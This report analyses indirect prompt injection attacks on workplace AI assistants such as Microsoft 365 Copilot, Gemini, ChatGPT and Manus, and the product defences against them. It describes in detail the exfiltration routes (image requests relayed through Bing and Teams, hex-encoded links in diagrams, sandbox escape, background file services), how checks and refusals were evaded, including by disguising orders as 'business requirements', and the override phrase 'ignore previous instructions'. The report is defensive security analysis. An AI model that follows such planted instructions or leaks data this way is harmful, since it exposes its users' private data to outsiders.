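Ravia introduces the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, instructions in an email from outside the organisation controlled what Copilot did with the organisation's internal data.

Ravia considers the term "indirect prompt injection" too broad to guide defences, and compares it to "buffer overflow", an error in which a program writes more data into a space in memory than the space can hold. Stack overflows are one type, and naming them separately helped engineers develop a specific defence called a stack canary. The program places a known value in the vulnerable part of memory and later checks whether it has changed. Ravia hopes a narrower name will also help engineers develop specific defences for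 AI assistants.

Indirect prompt injection refers to how an instruction reaches the assistant, while scope violation refers to the data the instruction then uses. The hidden line in a CV and the false total on an invoice are indirect injections, but they are not scope violations because they expose no private data.

Other papers have adopted the term, but Willison thinks the pattern isn't new and doesn't need a name, because language models have never been able to take account of where their tokens come from. *Silent Egress* (2026) explains a similar leak as a confused deputy combined with something close to server-side request forgery. Ravia's comparison with traditional security also describes a confused deputy.

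The narrower term would be worth using if it led to a defence like the canary, but that seems doubtful. A program can compare a canary exactly with its known value, but it has no such test for an email that refers to private data, because legitimate emails do this too. For example, Hansen's staff might ask the employee to check a figure against the signed contract. Software could keep outside passages away from internal files, but Copilot could then no longer compare the email with the contract, which is also the drawback of reducing the model's privileges. The term does draw attention to the mixing of outside passages with internal files, but so does Willison's lethal trifecta.

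Aim also had a commercial interest in presenting scope violations as a new category, since Ravia's post ends by recommending the company's own guardrails against them. This is no reason to doubt the flaws, which Microsoft acknowledged and fixed, but some of the claims about them go too far. Ravia writes of a "complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity", although in security, loss of integrity means that someone has altered data, and EchoLeak only copied it out.

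### What could have stopped it

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences. Some separate outside text from internal data. Developers could mark outside text in the context and tell the model not to follow instructions in it, or Copilot could answer only from internal sources unless the user asked for external ones. Other defences block routes through which data could leave, for example with a stricter list of allowed image sources or a server that loads only images whose addresses carry a valid digital signature.

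Their verdicts on the defences are inconsistent. They write that separating outside text "could have blocked EchoLeak", but in their table of defences, neither form of separation stops the zero-click leak. The defences that do stop it in the table are human approval, the stricter image list, the signed images and a list of permitted web addresses. They also call the table theoretical in one place and refer to "our tests" in another. They ran no experiments, so the table is best read as informed opinion.

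The table seems too harsh on the proposal to use internal sources by default. If Copilot never retrieves the hostile email, it cannot influence the answer. The proposal is weak where it allows exceptions, because an employee who asks for Hansen's latest emails would let outside text into the context.

The stricter image list may be less reliable than the table suggests. Reddy and Gujral recommend listing only those of the company's own servers that the app needs, without entries that cover whole groups of subdomains. But the Teams service was Microsoft's own, so Microsoft would also have had to check what each permitted server did with the addresses it received.

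Ravia writes that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, attributes the attack to Copilot's default configuration and says that organisations could set Copilot to ignore external email.

The timing of Microsoft's controls supports Ravia. In June 2025, after the fix, Microsoft's notice to administrators *MC1088731* (2025) announced a way to keep Copilot from processing emails with sensitivity labels, which organisations use to mark confidential material. A setting that excludes email from outside the organisation reached public preview only in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026), the setting is off by default, and its general release has been delayed to June 2027.

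*DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test of the setting with a message from Google. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The block also covers old messages, so an employee may get a different answer to the same question after the block is turned on. Mail from a sister company counts as external if that company has its own tenant. The article suggests that organisations could limit the block to likely targets, such as executives. In the purchasing department, the block would keep an email like Aim's away from Copilot, along with every message from Hansen.

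## Later attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft closed the gaps that EchoLeak had used, but researchers found others. Between October 2025 and December 2026 they published at least six more attacks on Copilot products, each of which got planted text to the model and then opened a way for data to leave. Two of them, Reprompt and CoSnitch, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, but an attack on the office product soon used the same kind of link as Reprompt.

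### A login button inside a diagram

In October 2025, the researcher Adam Logue published an attack that used a spreadsheet. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Logue hid instructions in white text across several sheets that took effect when a user asked Copilot to summarise the file. They changed the task in stages until Copilot was searching for the user's recent emails instead of summarising. Logue's attack made Copilot fetch the data first, whereas EchoLeak, as far as its finders described it, took data that was already in the context.

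Copilot then rewrote the emails in hexadecimal, which represents text with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. The result fits into a web address, and a user who glances at it will not recognise an email. Copilot put the address into a diagram written in Mermaid, a simple language for describing boxes and arrows in text, which the app then draws. The boxes can have links and styling, and Logue made one look like a login button. Clicking it sent the emails to the attacker's server. CyberMaterial reports that the click also brought up a mock Microsoft 365 login screen, to suggest that the user had to sign in to see the summary.

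Copilot already removed ordinary links to outside sites from its answers, but evidently not links inside a diagram. According to daily.dev, which summarises Logue's post, Microsoft fixed this by removing the ability to interact with such content in diagrams. This is more reliable than extending the filter to cover diagrams, because no code has to decide which links are safe, and few people will miss being able to click on a diagram. However, the fix did not stop the spreadsheet from influencing Copilot. CyberMaterial advised users to avoid summarising untrusted documents until they had the patch, which is hard to do in a purchasing department, where most spreadsheets come from suppliers.

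### Links that bring their own prompt

In January 2026 the security company Varonis published Reprompt, an attack that needed one click on a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot Personal ran as if the user had typed it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes two further techniques that the attack used to leak data.

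In one attack, Varonis got around Copilot's safeguard against sending data out by having Copilot carry out each action twice. The safeguard checked only the first request, so the second went through.

The other technique kept the attack going by having Copilot fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, which used Copilot's replies to help select later ones. If a reply revealed the victim's industry, for example, the next instruction could request details that would be valuable in that industry. According to Varonis, whose text was republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, this exchange continues even after the user has closed the chat. A security team that later finds the link will see only the opening prompt, which does not show what the attacker went on to take.

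Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News. SearchLeak, which Varonis published in June, did affect them. It targeted the product's Enterprise Search, which also accepted a prompt from a web address, and it took one click on a link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that the link led to a microsoft.com address, so the usual advice to check where a link goes would not have helped.

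The prompt made Copilot search the victim's data and put what it found into the address of an image. Copilot had code to remove dangerous markup from its answers, but the page displayed the output before this code had finished. A browser requests an image as soon as the markup appears, so it had already sent the request, with the data in its address, by the time the code removed the markup. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.

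The browser would still load images only from servers on Microsoft's list. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the list, and an attacker could make it pass the request on to their own server. This is called server-side request forgery, and the Teams service in EchoLeak had the same type of flaw.

Attackers traditionally use request forgery to get into a network. A public website that fetches any address a visitor supplies may also fetch pages from the company's private network, which the visitor cannot reach directly. In the attacks on Copilot, the traffic goes outward, from the employee's browser to Bing and then from Bing to the attacker. The image list controls only the first step. The second takes place between Microsoft's server and the attacker's, so a firewall at the employee's company can detect only the browser contacting Bing, which is routine.

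This is an easy mistake to make with a search engine. Its servers are built to fetch other people's pages and pictures, and one of them can end up on an image list written for a different purpose.

SearchLeak could reach the victim's mailbox, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. Varonis, in text republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, specifically mentions security codes. Many services email one-time codes for signing in or resetting a password, so a thief who can read the mailbox at the right moment may get into accounts outside Microsoft.

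### Asking Copilot about its own guardrails

Varonis found CoSnitch, which it published in August 2026, by questioning Copilot. Whenever Copilot declined a request, it explained why, and the researchers asked about the explanation. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that they called this "meta-hacking". Over a long conversation, they learned from Copilot how to build a link that would run a prompt as soon as the user clicked it.

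On its own, such a link could take only what the victim had shared with Copilot during their sessions. If the victim had connected Copilot to Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, an attacker could use the prompt to request the contents of those too, including any passwords in old emails. A web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked Copilot to summarise the page. Varonis warned that these instructions would remain even after the user changed their password, ended all sessions and re-enrolled their devices. Those measures work against someone who has broken into an account, but this attack involves no break-in, and the planted instruction is part of the account's own data.

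*Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* (Blake, 2026) notes that CoSnitch appears to be limited to Copilot Personal and that Varonis did not report any effect on the office version. That is weaker evidence than a test showing that the office version was safe. Prompts in links had also looked like a consumer problem in January, but by June they had worked against Enterprise Search.

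### Out of the code sandbox

In April 2025, Microsoft gave Microsoft 365 Copilot the ability to write and run short Python programs, which is useful for adding up a column of figures or drawing a chart. Bernard (2025), in *How we Rooted Copilot*, writes that Microsoft added the feature silently. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment on Microsoft's servers that is supposed to keep them away from everything else.

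Bernard found it easy to make Copilot run code the researchers chose, although it did not always comply. The team eventually gained root, the highest level of control over a system, inside the sandbox. Root access there is of little use to an attacker who cannot get out, because the sandbox exists to contain code that may be harmful.

Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of the data security company Rubrik, found an attack called ChatMate. A malicious document made Copilot start the code environment, and the code then broke out of its container, the sealed compartment it ran in, and into the host machine. This gave Rubrik a path to the victim's Microsoft 365 data. Rubrik also set up what it calls a prompt shell, a live connection through which a person could type instructions to the victim's Copilot.

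An attacker with a live connection can read each response and use it to choose the next request, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to write one email in advance and hope that Copilot would retrieve it alongside something valuable. In the Hansen example, the criminal could ask about the contract, learn that the employee had made notes on it, and then ask for the notes.

Rubrik calls this class of attack "Remote Prompt Execution", meaning adaptive two-way control of an assistant after a single trigger, and says ChatMate is the first publicly documented case. That depends on how narrowly the class is defined, because Reprompt also gave an attacker continuing two-way control after a single click, although its instructions came from a server and ChatMate's came from a person. ChatMate's real novelty is its escape to the host. The other attacks tricked Copilot into misusing features that worked more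 or less as Microsoft had built them, but ChatMate broke the isolation meant to contain such attacks.

### ReLeak's three exits

On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The report, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), came from Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security the year before. All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question, but they differ in how they send the data out.

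In one of these attacks, Copilot put the data into an image address, and the browser requested the image through Bing, which passed the request to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that the attack resembles SearchLeak, which had needed a click. TechRadar seems to name Teams instead of Bing, probably because it confused the attack with EchoLeak.

Another attack did not use the browser. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files for its user and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, where a Microsoft service processes them in the background. Cato had Copilot create a file containing a web address that included the stolen data. The background service then visited the address.

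In Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not the employee had opened the file, so closing the chat window would not have stopped it. The image list had no effect because it instructs browsers, and no browser was involved. An employee who looked back at the conversation might at most have wondered about an extra document.

The last attack used the code interpreter, the same feature that ChatMate had exploited. Settings inside the sandbox directed programs' network traffic through an intermediary. According to TechRadar, Cato had Copilot remove these settings, after which code in the sandbox could connect directly to the internet. Programs can ignore such settings, and here the attacker was writing the program. An effective block has to be somewhere that code in the sandbox cannot change, such as the network outside it.

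Antipov reports that Microsoft's documentation had guaranteed that such sandboxes have no incoming or outgoing traffic. A customer who had read it carefully would therefore have ruled out the code interpreter as a way for data to leave. The code interpreter is also available to agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

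Any one of the three exits was enough by itself. An attacker could also have combined them, though Cato did not demonstrate all three together, as Infosecurity Magazine points out. Copilot did not ask the employee for approval in any of the three cases. Microsoft requires approval before an agent does something that looks like sending, such as posting a message. Showing a picture, saving a document and running a calculation do not look like sending, and requiring approval for each would make the product tiresome to use.

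The table compares these attacks with EchoLeak. The last column includes only clicks on a link or button that the attacker supplied, not ordinary use of Copilot.

| Attack | Way in | Safeguard bypassed | Way out | Clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Email | Injection classifier, link filter, image list | Image request relayed by Teams | None |
| Mermaid chain | Hidden text in a spreadsheet | Removal of outside links | Fake login button in a diagram | One |
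| Reprompt (consumer) | Link containing a prompt | Leak check on the first request only | Copilot's requests to the attacker's server | One |
| SearchLeak | Link containing a prompt | Cleaning of output, image list | Image request relayed by Bing | One |
| CoSnitch (consumer) | Link containing a prompt, or a web page for the memory attack | Copilot's refusals | Data sent to the attacker's server | One |
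| ChatMate | Document | Isolation of the code sandbox | Live connection to the attacker | None after Copilot processes the document |
| ReLeak, Bing | Email | Injection classifier, image list | Image request relayed by Bing | None |
| ReLeak, documents | Email | Injection classifier; image list did not apply | Background service that opened an address in a new file | None |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Email | Injection classifier, network isolation | Direct connection from the sandbox | None |

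### AI agents as testers, and the "business requirement"

Cato's researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents to write test prompts, try them on Copilot, analyse the refusals and adjust the next attempt. Varonis had done something similar by hand with CoSnitch, using each refusal to decide what to try next. Copilot's explanations of its refusals help honest users understand why a request failed, but they are just as helpful to someone trying to get round the rule.

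A criminal could run the same loop. It seems to need no more access to Microsoft's systems than an ordinary subscription gives. An attacker could set up their own tenant, send it hostile emails and keep asking Copilot about them until one works. No employee of the target company would see the failed attempts. Das and colleagues also refined their hostile emails automatically, but they used a simulated assistant, whereas Cato's agents worked against Copilot itself.

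This way of searching also limits what we can conclude from the result. An agent that revises its prompt after every refusal is looking for one wording that works. Finding one shows that Copilot can be fooled, but not how often a less patient attacker's email would fool it, or whether the search was any harder in 2026 than it would have been in 2025.

Copilot refused the plain order but obeyed it when it was disguised as a business requirement. In a passage quoted by TechRadar, Cato says the key was to present the instruction as necessary to complete the user's task, and that Copilot then "treated the retrieved content as authority over its actions".

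This works because Copilot sometimes has to follow instructions from outsiders to do its job well. Suppose Hansen sends an honest email saying that every order must quote a customer number, and the purchasing employee asks Copilot to draft an order. Copilot should include the number, even though the rule came from an outsider and the employee never mentioned it, because the employee wants an order that Hansen will accept. Business documents contain many such rules, on forms, deadlines, reference codes and people to copy in, so an assistant that ignored them all would be safe but not very useful.

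No honest document would order an assistant to find passwords and send them somewhere, so developers can train a model to refuse such orders without making it much less useful. A false requirement looks like a genuine one, such as the customer number, so the model has to judge whether the step serves the user's purpose. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues had more success with attacks rewritten to blend in with the user's request. A new employee can also misjudge such a requirement, as happens in invoice fraud, but can ask a colleague.

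An outsider who sees only the refusal can't easily tell which part of Copilot rejected the direct order. If it was the XPIA classifier, the disguised version got through because it read like ordinary mail, as EchoLeak's email did. If it was the language model, the model had learned to reject orders in retrieved text but not instructions phrased as requirements. More training examples might improve either one, but only a refusal by the model itself would suggest that its own resistance had got stronger since EchoLeak.

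### Has there been "too little progress"?

Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe Microsoft's own protections are inadequate. The claim can still be checked against the published record, which supports different conclusions about how attacks get into Copilot and how data gets out.

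Cato has a strong case about the routes attackers use. Hostile text in an email steered Copilot in Rehberger's 2024 attack, which used invisible characters, and again in EchoLeak and ReLeak. In between, attacks through spreadsheets, other documents and links also worked. Copilot's refusal of a direct order is not much of an improvement, because EchoLeak's email had already avoided direct orders in 2025. But if the NCSC is right that prompt injection may never be fully cured, we should expect further successful injections against any vendor's assistant, and another one against Copilot does not by itself show that Microsoft has done badly.

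The routes by which data left Copilot are a fairer test of the fixes, because ordinary code controls them. Several of these routes seem to have stayed closed. None of the later attacks in the table used EchoLeak's link notation or its Teams relay, and none after Logue's used a link in a diagram. This is weak evidence, since a researcher who finds an old route closed has nothing to publish. Still, Cato's team knew EchoLeak's route well and would presumably have reused it if it were still open.

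TechRadar also credits Microsoft with introducing the image list after EchoLeak, but the list already existed in 2025 and EchoLeak had to bypass it, so it cannot count as progress.

Most of the new ways to get data out of Copilot came with new features, including diagrams, generated documents and the code interpreter. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by Rehberger, describes another route, through Copilot's preview of HTML, the language of web pages. Rehberger combined this route with planted memories to make a backdoor that persisted across conversations. Cato's report makes the same point about features, that as Copilot gains more ways to act, "that familiar weakness gains more ways out".

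Zenity Labs, which also studies attacks on AI agents, had predicted something like this in 2025, arguing that attackers no longer needed image tricks because agents now had tools that made collecting and sending data much easier. Two of ReLeak's three ways of sending data out fit the prediction. The third still used an image, loaded through a relay, about a year and a half after EchoLeak.

That third exit is the best evidence for Cato's complaint. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's Bing attack all relied on a Microsoft server that would fetch an address the attacker had chosen. ReLeak's document attack relied on a Microsoft service that did much the same outside the browser. Request forgery is an old kind of flaw, unrelated to language models, and engineers know how to look for it.

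EchoLeak became public in June 2025, giving Microsoft good reason to check what every server on Copilot's image list did with the addresses it received. Bing was already on that list, and a year later SearchLeak used it as a relay. Cato reported ReLeak's flaws to Microsoft in July and August 2026, within weeks of Varonis' publication, and one of them was another route through Bing. The two routes may have run through different parts of Bing, in which case Microsoft closed one and overlooked the other.

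## Other workplace assistants, and attacks seen in real use

Microsoft might have found the Bing and Teams relays sooner, but they were useful to attackers only because Copilot's model acts on text written by outsiders. Models from Google, OpenAI and smaller companies also act on such text. In tests, researchers have extracted private data from Gemini and ChatGPT, and the vendors have closed the routes the researchers used. Evidence that criminals are doing the same is much weaker, though it grew during 2026.

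### Gemini and the calendar invitation

Google Workspace is the main rival to Microsoft 365, and its assistant, Gemini, can answer questions from a user's mail, files and calendar. In January 2026 the security company Miggo published an attack on Gemini that used a calendar invitation. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), the attacker wrote instructions in the invitation's description, which had no effect until the user asked Gemini a harmless question, such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for one day, created a new event with the summary in its description, and gave the user an innocent answer.

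In many company calendars the attacker could open the new event and read the summary. The data left without a link, an image or a request to an outside server, so an image list like Copilot's would not have stopped the theft. As with EchoLeak, the user had to ask the assistant a question, although Miggo says the theft needed no "direct user interaction". Google has fixed the flaw.

A day's meetings are less valuable to an attacker than a mailbox, but they can still be sensitive. If Hansen's staff had sent such an invitation to the purchasing employee, they might have learned which of Hansen's competitors the employee was about to meet.

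In June 2026, the security company SafeBreach showed that phone notifications can also carry instructions to Gemini. According to *Vos notifications WhatsApp peuvent-elles retourner Google Gemini contre vous ?* (Baba Aissa, 2026), the researchers exploited the feature that reads summaries of incoming messages aloud. Their invisible instructions could make Gemini mislead the user, who was listening to the summary and had no particular reason to check the original messages.

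### ChatGPT with Gmail connected

Users can connect ChatGPT to Gmail, cloud storage, Microsoft Teams and other services, which gives it access to much the same material as Copilot, although it is not part of an office suite. The security company Radware found a flaw in these connections and named it ZombieAgent. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes four ways to exploit it. Hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT send data out before the user had seen the content, and a file could do the same once uploaded. An attacker could also plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, or use the victim's mailbox to spread the attack to other people, as a worm does. Radware reported that OpenAI had fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, but gave no details of the fix.

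The worm matters most to an organisation because its second victim receives the hostile email from a colleague. A setting that keeps external mail away from the assistant would stop the original message but not the copies sent between colleagues.

Check Point Research, part of another security company, found a less obvious route, through a shared internal store of software packages that ChatGPT uses. ChatGPT runs code in containers on OpenAI's servers. These have no direct internet access, and containers belonging to different accounts cannot contact each other. But they sometimes need to install software, so all of them could reach this store. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers found that a container could attach a note to an item in the store, and that a container from any other account could read it.

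The attacker left a note containing instructions in the store, then had to use a prompt or a shared conversation to get the victim's ChatGPT to look there. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT copied email from the victim's connected Gmail account into the store, where the attacker's own session picked it up. ChatGPT did this while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has closed this route.

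OpenAI's two restrictions on the containers worked as intended, but the email still reached a stranger because the designers had not treated the package store as a way for customers to communicate. Microsoft had made a similar mistake with the Teams service that EchoLeak used as a relay. Check Point warns that other platforms may have the same design.

### An email that ran code, and attacks on developers' tools

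Manus, an agent that can also connect to Gmail, had a defence that recognised hidden instructions and warned the user. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs triggered this warning with an email containing a hidden instruction, but noticed that Manus had started to follow the instruction before a security check interrupted it. Manus would therefore probably carry out an instruction that the check failed to recognise.

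Salt Labs tried several ways of disguising the instruction. The one that worked was a short piece of JavaScript in an obscure notation that uses only a few characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and in doing so ran the code on the server. It warned the user afterwards. A stranger's email had run a program in the agent's own environment, but the test code was harmless, so Salt Labs did not establish how much an attacker could have taken. Manus has since patched the flaw.

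Chang and colleagues compare six published attacks, only one of them on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In another, the attacker posts a fault report in a public GitHub repository. When a developer asks an agent to deal with it, the agent copies information from the developer's private repositories into a proposed change that anyone can read. An attack on Devin, a coding agent, uses two web pages. The first gets Devin to make its files available through a web server on its own machine, and the second gets it to open that server to the internet. A filter that checks each page separately may find nothing wrong with either.

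In the example closest to office work, a user asks a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. An instruction in a cell makes the model add data from other rows to its answer, encoded as control characters. The Mac's Terminal program interprets these characters and sends a network request containing the data. As with Copilot's images, the model only produces text, and the program that displays it sends the data.

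Rehberger, the researcher who reported several of the Copilot flaws, published one such report a day in August 2025. By the middle of the month, the series covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, Google's Jules, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and others (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). Most of these are coding tools, which are easier for an outside researcher to install and test than a company's office suite.

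That is one reason not to rank vendors by their number of published flaws. Copilot may have more because it is less secure, or because it is widely used and researchers have concentrated on it. To find out, researchers would need to run the same attacks against every product and count the failed attacks as well as the successful ones.

Google does not claim to have solved indirect prompt injection in Gemini. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that fixed rules outside the model limit where Gemini can send information, because no detector catches every attempt.

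### Planted instructions on public web pages

The attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers, which show that such attacks are possible but not that anyone has used them in practice. Investigators looking for real attacks have mostly searched the public web, because anyone can copy and scan it.

The largest academic search for prompt injections in real use is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, working with Giancarlo Pellegrino. They scanned 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked every match, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles that only discuss the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 285 sites, or about one site in 87,000. They found about 3,300 more through two search services that scan internet-connected machines.

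Most of these injections were not attacks on readers. The sites' own operators wrote about 81% of those in Common Crawl, more than half of them in the headers that a server sends with a page and a browser does not display. The most common template is a request that the model ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

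The team also tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise pages in four formats, over 5,200 trials. Models followed the planted instruction in at most 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and the smaller models followed it most often. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. An assistant that reduces an email to plain text before passing it to the model would lose the same structural cues.

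Nearly all the injections (99%) tried to override the model's task directly. This is partly because the researchers searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". EchoLeak's email would have matched few if any of them. The study's count is therefore good for crude injections but unreliable for careful ones.

Google carried out a similar sweep of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages. It searched for known injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match seemed out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or notices to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections aimed to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the user's files, but most seemed to be experiments by individual site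 owners. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It does not give the underlying counts, so the absolute increase could be small. The company Forcepoint also searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and reported live injections in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

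*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks that come closer to real crime. In December 2025 the group reported a scam page for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 also found pages with instructions meant to trigger unauthorised payments or destroy data, and counted 22 techniques for building and hiding such instructions.

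Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using the technique as a weapon, which fairly describes their intent, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an advertisement checker in real use. It rates the severity of each injection by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little information about which attempts succeed. Text addressed to machines often has an honest purpose. Unit 42's own article, for example, begins by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces.

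### Planted instructions in office mail

Evidence from web pages is an imperfect guide to the risk for an office assistant, because its most exposed source is the mailbox. Outsiders cannot scan private mailboxes, so the evidence on email comes from companies that process it.

Microsoft found links in email traffic with prompts that ask an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. This is the clearest case of real organisations trying to influence office assistants. The links came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies wanted recommendations rather than secrets, but Microsoft warns that an assistant that learns to trust a site may also trust whatever strangers write in the site's comments, which the companies probably did not intend.

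*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests what sellers could gain by planting instructions for assistants. In its experiment, the seller could write only the text about its own product and knew nothing about the user. That text told the assistant to favour the product, connect it to the user's known needs and offer help with the next step. Compared with neutral text, this raised the share of cases in which the user chose the product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. The users were language models, though, and real buyers may be harder to persuade. The links that Microsoft found are also much cruder than the text in this experiment.

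Criminals have also begun to target AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) says that in October 2026 the email security company Barracuda reported phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. Unlike the EchoLeak email, which was a researcher's test, these were sent by real criminals. They are evidence that criminals are attempting such attacks, but not that the attacks succeed. An attempt takes almost no effort, because adding a hidden paragraph to a phishing email does not make the visible part less persuasive.

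Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes programs, advertised on closed criminal forums from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One generated PDF looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and the scanning service VirusTotal found nothing malicious in it, because the only harmful thing in the file is a sentence. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would act on that sentence because of its position in the file. The calendar invitations resemble Miggo's attack on Gemini and appear in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting them.

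Proofpoint sells email security and would profit from alarm about prompt injection, but it writes that most reporting on the subject still comes from research and speculation. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

According to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*, Google's threat researchers caught a criminal group pasting weapon schematics into the comments of its malware so that AI security scanners would refuse to inspect the code. CTech's summary of Google's findings from the second quarter of 2026 also covers the theft of AI models and attacks on developers' tools, but no injection attacks on office assistants.

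### Why a lack of known thefts is weak evidence

None of these investigators reports a confirmed theft of an organisation's data through an office assistant. This is less reassuring if such thefts often go unnoticed or unreported.

Suppose each successful theft has the same probability, *d*, of coming to light, independently of the others. The probability that *n* thefts all stay hidden is then (1 − *d*)^*n*. If *d* is 1%, 300 thefts would have only about a 5% chance of all staying hidden, so a total above 300 is unlikely if none has come to light. If *d* is 0.1%, the corresponding total is about 3,000. Nobody has measured *d*, and the thefts would not be independent, because a gap in monitoring that hides one theft through a product will probably hide the next, so the absence of known thefts is weaker evidence of a low total than the formula suggests.

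The value of *d* is probably low. The victim usually sees nothing odd. Gemini gave a harmless reply in Miggo's test, ChatGPT answered the question in Check Point's, and Copilot did not list the hostile email among its sources in EchoLeak. The traffic also looks legitimate. As in the Bing attacks, the employer's firewall would record only a routine connection when data left through a shared calendar, and it would record nothing when data left through a package store inside OpenAI.

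An investigator who suspects a theft may also find that evidence is missing. One of the calendar invitations that Proofpoint describes contains an instruction to delete the prompt afterwards. Microsoft's sample searches for planted links cover at most the past 30 days, but a false memory can affect an assistant's answers for months. Many organisations have only partial logs of what their assistants read.

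Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that from February 2027 Google will require outside AI agents to connect to Workspace through Google's own interfaces. Each agent will need its own identifier, so administrators can distinguish its activity from that of ordinary programs. The interfaces also require the user's confirmation before an agent sends email or changes who can open a file. Better records should raise *d*, so a rise in reported incidents after that date might reflect better detection as well as more attacks.

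### Why it is still some evidence

Mass exploitation of workplace assistants does not seem to have happened by late 2026. Security companies have found scams, advertisements and phishing attempts, but no confirmed theft, and they are looking hard because the first confirmed case would bring them a great deal of attention. Victims would also discover some of the crimes themselves, since a criminal who steals data for extortion has to tell the victim, and a company that pays a false invoice eventually hears from the real supplier. Investigators would not always trace the loss back to an assistant, but they probably would have in some cases if such attacks had been happening on a large scale.

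Proofpoint's explanation for this is plausible too. A criminal who can get an employee's password with a fake login page has little reason to search for wording that fools Copilot, especially when Microsoft may block the attack the following week. Google makes a similar argument about effort, and adds that AI systems often could not carry out a malicious action reliably even when an injection had fooled them.

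These reasons are weakening as assistants become more capable and injection tools become cheaper. Cato's agents have already automated the search for a wording that works against Copilot. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication. The lack of reported attacks up to 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the number in 2027.

The silence is also least informative about quiet, targeted theft. If Hansen's staff obtained the note with the manufacturer's maximum price, they would not need to extort anyone or publish anything. They could quote just below the maximum, and the purchasing employee would have no reason to investigate an offer under the limit.

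## Defences built into the products

If nobody at the manufacturer would notice that Hansen had learned the maximum price, the assistant itself has to block the theft. Microsoft assumes that the model will follow some injected instructions, so it layers several defences. It calls some of them probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to work but may fail on any given attempt, so passing one test proves little. Others, such as Copilot's link filter and image list, are deterministic and work the same way whatever the model writes.

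| Layer | Type | What is certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Probabilistic | Nothing |
| Spotlighting | Probabilistic | Outside text arrives marked, but the model may still follow it |
| Classifier | Probabilistic | Nothing |
| Training the model to resist | Probabilistic | Nothing |
| Blocked exits | Deterministic | Data cannot leave by a route that the code covers |
| User approval | Deterministic pause, human decision | The action waits for a click |
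| Information-flow control | Deterministic | An action that breaks the policy does not run, if the labels are right |

### System prompts and Spotlighting

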